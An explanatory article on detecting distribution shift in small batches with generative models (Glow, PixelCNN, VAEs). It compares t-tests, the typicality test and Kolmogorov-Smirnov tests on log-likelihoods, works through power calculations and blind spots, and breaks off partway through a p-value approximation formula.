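# Detecting distribution shift with a generative model: t-tests, Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests and kernel discrepancies on small batches

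## What does it mean to test a batch against a generative model?

Distribution shift is a change in the source of the data a trained system receives. For example, a classifier trained on daylight photographs might start to receive photographs taken at night, or a detector in a physics laboratory might drift out of calibration. Predictive models have few guarantees outside the distribution they learned from, so their operators want to detect such changes. One family of methods uses a generative model, which is a probability distribution fitted to the original data that assigns a likelihood to any new data point. The operator collects a small group of new points (a batch), computes quantities from the model for each point, and tests whether the whole batch could plausibly have come from the original source.

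### Models that assign a likelihood

A generative model of images is a distribution $p(x;\theta)$ over images $x$, with parameters $\theta$. Training usually chooses $\theta$ to maximize the average log-likelihood of the $N$ training images, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \log p(x_n;\theta)$. For continuous data, $p$ is a density, so it can exceed one, and only its integral over a region is a probability. Researchers still call $\log p(x;\theta)$ the log-likelihood of $x$, whatever the source of $x$.

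Three types of model recur in the experiments:

- A normalizing flow, such as Glow, passes an image through an invertible function $f$ to a vector with a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. Its log-likelihood is exact: $\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log|\det \partial f/\partial x|$, where the last term corrects for the way $f$ stretches or squeezes volume.
- An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN, multiplies the probabilities of the pixels one after another, each given the pixels before it. This likelihood is exact too.
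- A variational autoencoder (VAE) generates an image from an unobserved vector. Its likelihood is an integral over all such vectors, which is intractable, so users compute a lower bound or an approximation by random sampling.

Generative adversarial networks, another well-known family, are unsuitable here because they offer no tractable likelihood, as Kim and Yoon (2026) note in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*.

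### The hypotheses and the two errors

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, can be used to test a batch of $M = 10$ new images. The null hypothesis is that all ten are independent draws from the distribution that produced the training photographs. The alternative is that they are independent draws from some other distribution $Q$, about which the tester assumes nothing. A test reduces the ten images to one number, the test statistic, and rejects the null hypothesis when that number passes a threshold.

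The test makes a type-I error, or false alarm, if it rejects ten ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, and a type-II error, or miss, if it accepts ten pictures of house numbers. The level is the type-I error rate that the tester chooses to allow. At level 0.01, about ten in every thousand batches of CIFAR-10 photographs should raise an alarm. Power is the share of shifted batches that the test rejects. If it rejects 600 of 1,000 batches of house numbers, its power is 0.6 and its type-II error rate is 0.4. A stricter level raises the threshold, which lowers power, so a fair comparison of tests holds the level fixed. Passing the test doesn't prove that a batch came from CIFAR-10, because ten images may be too few to detect a shift.

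A test's power depends on the shift it has to detect. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that, for practically any statistic used to test a single data point, there is a distribution $Q$ that differs from the training distribution but that the test rejects exactly as often as genuine data. Many points share the same value of the statistic, and $Q$ moves probability among them. Suppose the statistic is the log-likelihood and a thousand images have equal probability. A source that replaces all thousand with one of them, at their combined frequency, leaves the distribution of log-likelihoods unchanged. A larger batch does not help a test that uses only log-likelihoods, because ten or a hundred of them have the same distribution under both sources. No ranking of tests can therefore hold for every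 possible shift.

### Batch against model, or batch against data

Rolke (2026) gives the usual definitions of two kinds of test in *Power Studies For Two-Sample and Goodness-of-Fit Methods For Multivariate Data*. A goodness-of-fit test checks whether a sample came from a specified distribution, while a two-sample test checks whether two samples came from the same unspecified distribution. With a generative model, a goodness-of-fit test compares the batch with the model itself, and a two-sample test compares it with a reference sample of $N$ known data points. A hybrid method is to generate a sample from the model and run a two-sample test between that sample and the batch. In Rolke's simulations, the hybrid became competitive only when the generated sample was larger than the real one, and he prefers a direct goodness-of-fit test wherever one is feasible.

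If the model were perfect, the goodness-of-fit and two-sample problems would coincide. Trained models are imperfect, so a batch of ordinary photographs violates the goodness-of-fit null hypothesis while satisfying the two-sample one. An alarm would correctly detect the model's error, but that wouldn't help an operator who wants to know about the data. Liu and Briol (2024) point out in *On the Robustness of Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Tests* that such a test will reject any imperfect model once the sample is large enough. *Model Assessment Tools for a Model False World* (2010) bases a measure on this effect, the "model credibility index", which is the sample size at which a goodness-of-fit test rejects the model half the time.

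Small batches offer some protection because a slight misfit is hard to detect with ten points, but a deep generative model's misfit may not be slight. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, compared two reference values for a batch's mean log-likelihood, one computed from images the model generated and one from the training images. They trained Glow on FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and tested it on batches of 25 images of letters from NotMNIST. The test rejected every batch when the reference came from the training images and none when it came from generated images. The choice of reference mattered much less on natural images, except in batches of two.

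A bad model does less harm to a two-sample test on log-likelihoods, because the test uses the model only as a function that turns images into numbers. If the batch and the reference sample come from the same distribution, so do their numbers, however poor the function. A poor model therefore reduces the test's power but doesn't change its significance level, provided the model hasn't overfitted the reference points.

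One advantage of goodness-of-fit tests is that they can work without stored data. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (K, S and Krishnan, 2026) builds one for a class of models simple enough that the threshold can be derived from the model alone. The derivation treats the model as the in-distribution, so it has the difficulty described above. Knowing the reference distribution exactly can also help when data is scarce. On text from language models, where the model is the reference distribution, *Model Equality Testing* (2024) reports that the best goodness-of-fit tests beat two-sample tests below about 1,000 samples and lost to them above that.

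### Why low likelihood is not enough

The oldest detector of this kind flags any input whose likelihood falls below a threshold, assuming that unfamiliar data gets low likelihood. It needs neither a batch nor a reference sample at test time. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed that this assumption can fail badly. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and evaluated it on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of values in the image (3,072 here), so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Unseen CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 and SVHN images 2.389, a difference of about 3,300 bits per image in favour of the house numbers.

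The entire histogram of SVHN log-likelihoods was shifted toward higher values, so a few odd images did not cause the effect. PixelCNN, a VAE and an average over five Glow models all showed the same pattern. A Glow trained on FashionMNIST gave higher likelihood to MNIST's handwritten digits than to FashionMNIST's images of clothing. However, when Glow was trained on SVHN instead, it did not give higher likelihood to CIFAR-10.

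The problem persists in models newer than those of 2018. Kim and Yoon still use CIFAR-10 against SVHN as a test case, and cite AUROC values below 10% for it. This means that a random SVHN house number has less than a one in ten chance of getting a higher anomaly score than a random CIFAR-10 photograph, while random guessing would give one in two. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found the same paradox in flow models for speech synthesis.

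Researchers disagree about the cause. Nalisnick and colleagues concluded in 2018 that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, meaning that its pixel values have roughly the same mean but a smaller variance, which puts the images nearer the peak of the density. To check this, they reduced the variance of images by pulling the pixels towards grey, and the likelihood rose.

In high dimensions, an image can have high density and still be untypical. For example, a Gaussian distribution centred on an all-grey image, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of 3,072 dimensions, has its highest density at that image, yet nearly every draw lies about $\sigma\sqrt{3072} \approx 55\sigma$ away from it. The distribution almost never produces anything like the grey image, even though the log-density there is 3,072/2 = 1,536 natural-log units higher than at a typical draw.

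Zhang and colleagues reject this explanation for SVHN. They argue that nobody would expect a house number among CIFAR-10 images even after infinitely many draws, so a perfect model would give it zero density, and the high likelihood must be a model error. That seems plausible for house numbers, but it changes little for someone choosing a test, because existing models make this error, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that methods motivated by the geometric argument may work by correcting for it.

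On either account, a test has to reject a batch whose likelihoods are too high as well as one whose likelihoods are too low. A larger batch of house numbers would only make a one-sided test worse, because the batch's mean log-likelihood would fall more reliably on the side that the test accepts. The same consistency helps a two-sided test. However, a two-sided test still cannot detect a shift that leaves the log-likelihoods unchanged.

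### Why batches are small, and what that costs

Practical use favours small batches. A filter that decides whether a classifier should process an input has to judge inputs one at a time, as Zhang and colleagues observe. Each additional input in the batch delays the decision or lets more doubtful inputs through before it is made. Large batches may also mix inputs from different sources. If only 5 of 25 images have shifted, the batch mean moves a fifth as far as it would if all 25 had. In their 2019 comparison, Nalisnick and colleagues accordingly used batches of 2, 10 and 25, and ran every test at level 0.01 (which they write as $\alpha = 0.99$).

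The price is noise. The variance of an average over $M$ independent points is the variance of a single point divided by $M$, so the standard deviation falls only with $\sqrt{M}$. Suppose single log-likelihoods have standard deviation $\sigma$ and a shift moves their mean by $\delta$ without changing their spread. Under a normal approximation, a two-sided test at level 0.01 that knows $\sigma$ and the in-distribution mean has power of about $\Phi(\delta\sqrt{M}/\sigma - 2.58)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For two sizes of shift this gives:

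| Shift in mean log-likelihood | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 | M = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\delta = 0.5\sigma$ | 3% | 16% | 47% | over 99% |
| $\delta = \sigma$ | 12% | 72% | 99% | over 99% |

These figures are idealised, since real log-likelihoods are not exactly normal and most shifts also change their spread. They still show how strongly detection depends on batch size. A test that nearly always detects a shift with 25 images misses the same shift almost nine times in ten with two.

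With so few points, it matters a lot what a test computes from each one. Student's t-test compares the mean log-likelihood of the batch with that of the reference sample. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares the cumulative distributions of the log-likelihoods, which give the share of each sample at or below every value. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with a Fisher kernel takes the gradient of each image's log-likelihood, with respect to either the model's parameters or the pixels, and measures how far the batch's average gradient is from that of the reference sample.

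## How does a t-test on mean likelihood work, and which shifts does it miss?

The t-test uses less information than the other two methods because it compares only mean log-likelihoods. It can therefore miss even a very large shift if the mean log-likelihood stays the same. The typicality test, which Nalisnick and colleagues proposed in 2019, is almost the same test with a different threshold, so it has the same weakness.

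### Student's test with a large reference sample

Let $\bar\ell_M$ be the mean log-likelihood of the batch, $\bar\ell_N$ that of the reference sample, and $s_M^2$ and $s_N^2$ the two sample variances. Student's statistic, as given in Penn State's *Tests of the Equality of Two Means*, is

$$T = \frac{\bar\ell_M - \bar\ell_N}{s_p\sqrt{1/M + 1/N}}, \qquad s_p^2 = \frac{(M-1)s_M^2 + (N-1)s_N^2}{M+N-2}.$$

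The pooled variance $s_p^2$ is a weighted average of the two sample variances. If both samples come from the same normal distribution, $T$ follows a t-distribution with $M+N-2$ degrees of freedom, and the test rejects when $|T|$ exceeds the critical value for the chosen level.

Textbook examples usually have two samples of similar size. Here the batch might contain 10 images and the reference sample all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, which simplifies the formula a lot. The batch contributes only 9 parts in 50,008 to the pooled variance, so $s_p$ is practically the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the training log-likelihoods. The $1/N$ term is negligible next to $1/M$, and with 50,008 degrees of freedom the t-distribution is practically a normal distribution. What remains is a z-test, which is a test of a mean whose standard deviation is already known. At level 0.01 it rejects when

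$$|\bar\ell_M - \bar\ell_N| > 2.576\,\sigma/\sqrt{M}.$$

The earlier power formula for such a test assumed that a shift of $\delta$ in the mean leaves the spread unchanged. If the shifted log-likelihoods have a standard deviation of $r\sigma$ instead, the power under the same normal approximation is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta\sqrt{M}/\sigma - 2.576}{r}\right) + \Phi\!\left(\frac{-\delta\sqrt{M}/\sigma - 2.576}{r}\right).$$

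The table below gives the rejection distance and the power against a shift of one standard deviation ($\delta = \sigma$), both calculated from the two formulas rather than measured in experiments.

| Batch size | Test rejects if the batch mean is off by more than | Power, same spread | Power, half the spread | Power, double the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.82σ | 12% | 1% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.81σ | 72% | 88% | 62% |
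| 25 | 0.52σ | 99% | over 99% | 89% |

With two images, the shift is smaller than the rejection distance, so the test detects it only when noise pushes the batch mean past that distance. A narrower spread makes this less likely. With ten or more images, the shift exceeds the rejection distance, and a narrower spread makes detection more likely.

If the spread changes and the mean doesn't, a larger batch doesn't help the test detect the shift. When the spread doubles, the test rejects about 20% of batches whether they contain two images or two hundred, because the noise and the threshold shrink at the same rate. When the spread halves, it rejects almost none, fewer than the 1% of ordinary batches it rejects by design.

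### Why Welch's version fails on pairs

Statisticians often recommend Welch's t-test when the two samples may have different variances. It replaces the pooled variance with a separate estimate from each sample:

$$T_W = \frac{\bar\ell_M - \bar\ell_N}{\sqrt{s_M^2/M + s_N^2/N}}, \qquad \nu = \frac{\left(s_M^2/M + s_N^2/N\right)^2}{\dfrac{(s_M^2/M)^2}{M-1} + \dfrac{(s_N^2/N)^2}{N-1}},$$

where $\nu$ is the approximate number of degrees of freedom. With tens of thousands of reference images, the terms in $s_N^2/N$ vanish and $\nu$ is close to $M-1$. In effect, the batch alone has to supply the estimate of its own noise.

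Two images give a very poor estimate of the standard error of the mean log-likelihood, since the estimate is just half the distance between the two values. At one degree of freedom and level 0.01, the two-tailed critical value is 63.657, compared with 2.576 for the normal distribution, according to University of West Florida's *Critical Values for Student's t Distribution*. So Welch's test rejects a pair only if its mean is at least about 32 times as far from the training mean as the two log-likelihoods are from each other.

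By a similar calculation, this happens for about 2% of pairs after a shift of one standard deviation. Even after a shift of ten standard deviations, the test misses the shift in more than 80% of pairs. Welch's disadvantage shrinks as the batch grows. For a shift of one standard deviation, Welch's test has a power of about 50% with ten images, compared with 72% for Student's. With 25 images, the figures are 98% and 99%.

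The usual reason for preferring Welch's test to Student's, that unequal variances can mislead a comparison of means, doesn't apply to shift detection. The null hypothesis here is that both samples come from the same distribution, which implies equal variances. If Student's test rejects a batch because its log-likelihoods are too spread out, the batch has still shifted, so the alarm is correct.

Nalisnick and colleagues say they used Student's t-test, and their results are consistent with that. For example, their test rejected 44% of pairs of SVHN images under a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. Welch's version would reject that many only if the shift were about 26 standard deviations. Someone repeating the comparison could run Welch's version by accident, because R's standard t-test function uses it unless the user specifies equal variances.

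### The typicality test

The typicality test starts from a definition in information theory. The entropy of a distribution $p$ is the average negative log-likelihood of its own draws, $H(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[-\log p(x)]$. A batch of $M$ independent points belongs to the typical set of $p$ if its average negative log-likelihood is within some small $\epsilon$ of the entropy:

$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - H(p)\right| \le \epsilon.$$

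Once $M$ is large enough, a batch drawn from $p$ falls in this set with probability above $1-\epsilon$, because the average of many negative log-likelihoods converges to its expected value by the law of large numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues turned this definition into a decision rule that accepts a batch only if it is in the typical set.

Two quantities are missing in practice, because a deep generative model has no formula for its entropy and the definition doesn't provide a value for $\epsilon$. The algorithm estimates both from data. Before deployment, the operator:

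1. computes the average negative log-likelihood of the $N$ training images, $\hat H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \log p(x_n;\theta)$, as the estimate of entropy;
2. draws $K$ batches of size $M$, with replacement, from validation images that the model didn't train on (the 2019 experiments used $K = 50$);
3. computes for each of these batches the distance between its average negative log-likelihood and $\hat H$;
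4. takes the 0.99 quantile of the $K$ distances as the threshold $\epsilon$, for a level of 0.01.

The operator computes the average negative log-likelihood of each new batch and rejects the batch if this average differs from $\hat H$ by more than the threshold. Each batch size needs its own threshold because averages over smaller batches vary more.

The theory behind this is weaker for small batches, because the guarantee about typical sets requires a large $M$. Nalisnick and colleagues argue that a single high-dimensional image can stand in for a long sequence if its likelihood splits into a product over pixels. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reply that the known concentration results cover only special classes of distribution, and that natural images don't clearly belong to any of them. This gap in the theory matters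 less because the threshold is a quantile computed from real validation batches. If likelihoods vary widely between single images, the quantile is larger and the test is less powerful.

### One statistic, two thresholds

The typicality test and Student's test both measure the distance between the mean log-likelihood of the batch and that of the training set. Changing the sign from log-likelihood to negative log-likelihood doesn't affect an absolute difference. If $\hat\epsilon$ is the typicality statistic, then for large $N$

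$$|T| \approx \frac{\sqrt{M}}{\sigma}\,\hat\epsilon.$$

At a fixed batch size, the two tests therefore rank batches in practically the same order of suspicion and differ only in their thresholds. Student's test sets its threshold at $2.576\,\sigma/\sqrt{M}$, which relies on the normal approximation and on the training images having the same mean log-likelihood as new images from the same source. The typicality test sets its threshold from validation batches, which avoids both assumptions but adds the noise of estimating a 0.99 quantile from 50 resampled batches.

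The t-test's null hypothesis is that the means are exactly equal, so with a very large batch it would detect any real difference between them. Nalisnick and colleagues write that it "will reject for any $\epsilon > 0$", so they expected it to be "overly conservative". Taken literally, this is wrong, because the t-test accepts two images whose mean is 1.8 standard deviations off. Like the t-test's threshold, the typicality test's threshold shrinks as the batch grows, but it stops at the gap between the training and validation means.

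That gap exists because models fit their training data slightly too well. If the gap were a tenth of $\sigma$, the t-test would reject half of ordinary batches at a batch size of about 660 images. With 25 images or fewer, a gap of that size has little effect, and in the 2019 experiments the two tests had similar false-alarm rates.

### Shifts that leave the mean unchanged

The blind spot of both tests follows from a short identity. Let $q$ be the distribution of the incoming data and $p$ the model. Adding and subtracting $\log q(x)$ inside the expectation gives

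$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[-\log p(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[-\log q(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

The first term is the entropy of the new data, which measures how varied it is. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how badly $p$ describes data from $q$. It is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are the same. For a perfect model, the training mean is $H(p)$, so the shift moves the mean negative log-likelihood by

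$$H(q) - H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, used this identity to explain why a model trained on photographs assigns higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to the photographs. House numbers are simpler, so their entropy is lower, and the drop in entropy can outweigh the divergence. They also pointed out that a typicality test accounts for the entropy of the training data but not of the incoming data. If the drop in entropy exactly equals the divergence, the mean doesn't change and neither test can detect the shift, however large the batch.

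With a perfect model, a shift can leave the mean log-likelihood unchanged only if the new data has lower entropy than the training data. Any shift to equally or more varied data must lower the mean, so the t-test will detect it with a large enough batch. The shifts it misses are towards less varied data in less probable regions.

The divergence in such a case can be very large. Suppose the model is a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, and the new data come from a Gaussian with half the standard deviation, centred 0.866 from zero in every dimension. The model's log-likelihood depends only on the sum of the squared coordinates. The average squared coordinate of the new data is $0.866^2 + 0.5^2 = 1$, the same as under the model, so the mean log-likelihood is also the same. The divergence equals the drop in entropy, which is 2,129 nats.

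A single new image would be enough to detect this shift from the data itself, because the average of its coordinates is about 48 standard deviations from the expected value. But a t-test on likelihoods would reject only about one batch in 10,000. The log-likelihoods of the new data have the same mean as before but a smaller spread, so the mean log-likelihood of a shifted batch is usually closer to the expected value than that of a genuine batch.

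Wang and colleagues give an even more extreme case, in which a transformation turns each normal image into a sequence of independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one, and a typicality test checks the average square of the sequence. Each outlier is a sequence that repeats the two coordinates of a random point on a circle of radius $\sqrt2$. Its average square is always exactly one, so the test can never reject it. A test for correlation between elements two places apart would detect the repetition.

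### The blind spot in trained models

A trained model is never perfect, so the training mean is not $H(p)$ but $H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p)$, where $P$ is the true distribution of the training data. The blind spot is then every $q$ that satisfies

$$H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p).$$

An experiment by Kim and Yoon implies that such distributions are easy to construct. They added Gaussian noise to SVHN images and computed the likelihoods with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. With noise of standard deviation 0.001, most house numbers still had higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 photographs. Above about 0.01, almost all had lower likelihoods, as expected, since noise increases the entropy of the images. At some noise level in between, the mean likelihood of the noisy house numbers must equal that of the photographs, and a test based on the mean would fail to detect the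 shift even though the images still show house numbers.

The test can also miss shifts without any such adjustment. Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on the celebrity portraits in CelebA and evaluated it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The histograms of log-likelihoods all peaked at nearly the same value. The mean for the CIFAR images was closer to the training mean than the mean for unseen portraits, so any threshold that rejected the CIFAR images would also have rejected the portraits. They found a similar overlap for a PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST and tested on the letters of NotMNIST.

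In both cases, the other kinds of model they trained produced less overlap on the same data. The entropies $H(q)$ and $H(P)$ don't depend on the model, so the differences between models must come from the two divergence terms, which measure how well the model fits each source. A tester therefore can't tell from the data alone whether the t-test will miss a shift. This also supports Zhang and colleagues' view that model error is part of the problem.

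A test on single images can have the same problem. Wang and colleagues trained an autoregressive model on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, and scored each image by how far its likelihood was from the median. Against CIFAR-10, this score had an AUROC of 0.55, close to guessing. A score based on correlations among the model's pixel-by-pixel prediction errors had an AUROC of 0.85. The model's predictions therefore contained evidence of the shift that was averaged out in the likelihood.

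One remedy is to divide the likelihood by that of a second, more general model $r$. The entropy term then cancels, and the mean log-ratio over $q$ is $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,r) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem suggest that this explains the good results of likelihood-ratio methods. A test on the mean log-ratio would still miss any shift that leaves the difference between the two divergences the same as for the training data.

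### The typical-set condition

Nalisnick and colleagues claim that their test is consistent, meaning that it detects a shift with near certainty as the batch grows, unless the typical set of $q$ lies inside the typical set of $p$. In their proof, they assume that the mean negative log-likelihood of the new data equals $H(p)$ and conclude that every batch typical of $q$ must also be typical of $p$. This doesn't follow, because a batch is typical of $q$ if its average log-density under $q$ is close to the expected value, and that doesn't determine its average log-density under $p$.

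A one-dimensional example disproves the claim. Let $p$ be a standard normal distribution and $q$ a uniform distribution between $-\sqrt3$ and $\sqrt3$. Both have mean square one, so both have a mean negative log-likelihood under $p$ of 1.419, and the test can't separate them at any batch size. Every batch of points in the interval is typical of $q$, because $q$ has the same density throughout. That includes a batch of zeros, whose average negative log-likelihood under $p$ is 0.919. This is 0.5 below the mean, so the batch is outside the typical set of $p$ for any $\epsilon$ below 0.5. The typical set of $q$ is therefore not inside that of $p$, and the test still fails.

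The t-test misses a shift when the mean likelihoods are equal. This is much easier to satisfy than Nalisnick and colleagues' condition that one typical set lies inside the other, so the test misses more shifts than their condition suggests. They are right that a model with high entropy leaves more room for missed shifts, since any shift the test misses with a perfect model must have lower entropy than the model.

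It also leads them to a doubtful explanation of one of their own results. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 rejected only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches even at $M = 150$, and they attribute this to CIFAR-10 being a subset of CIFAR-100. But their condition would require the typical set of CIFAR-100 to lie inside that of CIFAR-10, which is the reverse. A simpler explanation is that the two datasets have almost the same mean log-likelihood under this model. If their standard deviations are also equal, 20% power at that batch size corresponds to a difference in means of about $0.14\sigma$, and detecting it 99% of the time would take batches of roughly 1,200 images.

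## What does a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on likelihoods add, and why did it fail on batches of two?

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares the whole distribution of log-likelihoods in the batch with that of the reference sample, so with enough images it can detect shifts that leave the mean unchanged. It has little advantage over the t-test when the batch has only a few images. In the 2019 experiments it rejected no batches of two, probably because of the formula the statistical software used to compute p-values rather than the test itself.

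### The largest gap between two curves

The empirical cumulative distribution of a sample, $\hat F(t)$, is the share of its values at or below $t$. It climbs from 0 to 1 with a step at each value. If $\hat F_M$ is the curve for the batch's log-likelihoods and $\hat F_N$ the curve for the reference sample, the KS statistic is the largest vertical gap between them:

$$D = \max_t \left|\hat F_M(t) - \hat F_N(t)\right|.$$

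$D$ reaches its maximum of 1 only if the log-likelihoods in the batch are all higher or all lower than every log-likelihood in the reference sample.

SciPy's *KStwo Distribution*, a documentation page for a Python library, works through an example with five values. They come from a normal distribution whose mean is half a standard deviation higher than that of the comparison distribution. The same numbers can stand for the log-likelihoods of five images, measured in standard deviations from the reference mean:

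| Log-likelihood | Share of reference at or below | Share of batch below | Share of batch at or below | Larger gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.59 | 0.056 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.144 |
| −0.66 | 0.254 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.146 |
| 0.55 | 0.708 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.308 |
| 0.78 | 0.782 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.182 |
| 1.28 | 0.899 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.101 |

The largest gap always occurs at one side of a step, because the batch's curve is flat between steps while the reference curve keeps rising. Here the gap is largest just below the value 0.55, where the reference curve has reached 0.708 but only two of the five batch values have appeared, so $D = 0.308$. An in-distribution batch produces a $D$ at least this large with probability 0.63, which is the p-value, so the test accepts the batch. A t-test would accept it too, since the mean of the five values is only 0.07.

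### Critical values for a large reference sample

A large reference sample simplifies the KS test much as it simplifies the t-test. With 50,000 reference images, random error in the reference curve is around 0.002, so the curve is practically the true distribution and the test becomes a one-sample test. Simard and L'Ecuyer (2011) collect the formulas for this test in *Computing the Two-Sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distribution*. At level 0.01, the test rejects when $D$ exceeds about 0.93 for two images, 0.49 for ten and 0.32 for 25.

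These critical values hold for every generative model. $D$ depends only on the order of the log-likelihoods, so any increasing transformation leaves it unchanged, as *Revisiting Flow Generative Models for Group-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jiang, Sun and Yu, 2022) points out. Unlike the t-test, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does not require normally distributed log-likelihoods.

The disadvantage of using only the order is that $D$ ignores how extreme a value is. Changing one image in a batch of ten can change $D$ by at most 0.1. If nine images are ordinary and the tenth has a log-likelihood ten standard deviations too low, the batch mean falls by about one standard deviation. That is enough for the t-test to reject the batch, but the KS test would probably accept it.

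### Changes in spread and shape

Nalisnick and colleagues describe the KS test as stronger than their typicality test because it checks "equivalence in all moments", not just the mean. With a large enough batch, the KS test detects any difference between two distributions of log-likelihoods. But this can take many more than 25 images, because a change in spread produces only a small gap between their cumulative distribution curves.

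The table below assumes normal log-likelihoods and a large reference sample. The gap is what a very large batch would show. The batch sizes are calculated, not experimental, and are roughly where each test has at least an even chance of detecting the shift. The KS batch sizes are somewhat overestimated, because noise can produce a larger gap elsewhere on the curve.

| Change in the log-likelihoods | Largest gap | Images needed, KS test | Images needed, t-test |
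|---|---|---|---|
| Mean moves by σ | 0.38 | 17 | 7 |
| Mean moves by 0.5σ | 0.20 | 66 | 27 |
| Spread doubles or halves, same mean | 0.16 | 100 | never |
| Spread falls to 0.66σ, same mean | 0.10 | 270 | never |

The last row corresponds to the earlier example of a narrower, off-centre Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions. The KS test needs hundreds of images to detect that shift, although the pixel values of a single image would reveal it.

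Small batches also limit how much narrowing the KS test can detect. Suppose every image in a batch has the median log-likelihood of the reference sample, so the batch has no spread. The batch's curve then jumps from 0 to 1 where the reference curve is at 0.5, so $D = 0.5$. At level 0.01, the critical value is 0.51 for nine images and first drops below 0.5 at ten. A test on nine images or fewer would therefore accept this batch.

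The KS test can detect Wang and colleagues' outliers from a batch of ten images. The typicality test misses these outliers because their average square is always exactly one. In a KS test on the average squares, all ten therefore have the same value. If a fraction $u$ of the reference sample lies at or below that value, the KS statistic $D$ is at least as large as both $u$ and $1-u$. One of these must be 0.5 or more, so the test rejects every batch of ten such outliers.

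The KS test also loses some power because it is so general. According to lecture notes from the University of Maryland, very general tests "lack optimal power for specific situations". A shift in the mean is one such situation, and the table shows that the t-test detects it with fewer than half as many images as the KS test needs.

### What the likelihoods leave out

Like any test based only on log-likelihoods, the KS test can't detect a shift that leaves their distribution unchanged. For example, suppose we take genuine draws from a standard Gaussian model and replace every coordinate with its absolute value. The log-likelihood depends only on squared coordinates, so each altered draw has the same log-likelihood as the original. The test therefore rejects altered batches at the same 1% rate as genuine ones, at any batch size. Yet a single altered vector would be conclusive evidence of a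 shift, because a genuine draw has 3,072 positive coordinates with probability $2^{-3072}$.

Trained models can come close to this extreme, as the PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST did with NotMNIST letters. Nalisnick and colleagues call such overlaps a "fundamental limitation" of using the distribution of likelihoods, and this limitation also applies to the KS test. Jiang and colleagues apply the KS statistic to random projections of a flow's latent vectors instead of to log-likelihoods.

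### Zero rejections on every pair

Nalisnick and colleagues ran the KS test with six trained models, each on one in-distribution dataset and two others. For batches of two, the rejection rate was 0.00 in all 18 cases. Overlapping likelihoods can't explain this, since the t-test did detect shifts in batches of two. Under a Glow trained on SVHN, for instance, it rejected 95% of CIFAR-10 pairs and practically all ImageNet pairs.

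The results on in-distribution data also suggest that the test could not reject a pair at all. Each run divided 5,000 test images into 2,500 pairs. A test at level 0.01 should raise a false alarm for about 25 of them, a rate of 0.01, but the reported rate was 0.00 for all six models.

The KS test itself doesn't have this problem. For a batch of $M$ and a large reference sample, Simard and L'Ecuyer give an exact p-value of $2(1-D)^M$ whenever $D$ is at least $1 - 1/M$. For two images this becomes

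$$p = 2(1-D)^2, \qquad D \ge \tfrac12.$$

Setting $p = 0.01$ gives $D = 1 - \sqrt{0.005} = 0.929$. The gap is that large only if both log-likelihoods lie in the top 7.07% of the reference sample or both lie in the bottom 7.07%. For an in-distribution pair, this happens with probability $2 \times 0.0707^2 = 0.01$.

For pairs, then, the KS test works much like a test of the mean. It rejects when both values are extreme in the same direction and never when they are on opposite sides of the median. If the spread doubles, it rejects about 11% of pairs, compared with 20% for the t-test. Its power against a change in the mean is slightly lower than the t-test's, again assuming normal log-likelihoods with an unchanged spread:

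| Shift in mean log-likelihood | t-test, M = 2 | Exact KS test, M = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 12% | 10% |
| 2σ | 60% | 49% |
| 3σ | 95% | 88% |

In the last row, the t-test has 95% power, which matches its rejection rate on CIFAR-10 pairs under the SVHN model. An exact KS test should also have detected most of those pairs.

### A p-value that cannot fall below 0.011

Exact p-values for two samples take more work to compute, so software has often used an approximation designed for large samples. Its input is an effective sample size, $n = MN/(M+N)$, which is close to $M$ when the reference sample is large. The formula is

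$$\lambda = \left(\sqrt n + 0.12 + \frac{0.11}{\sqrt n}\right) D, \qquad p \approx 2\sum_{j=1}^{\infty} (-1)^{j-1} e^{-2j^2\lambda^2},$$

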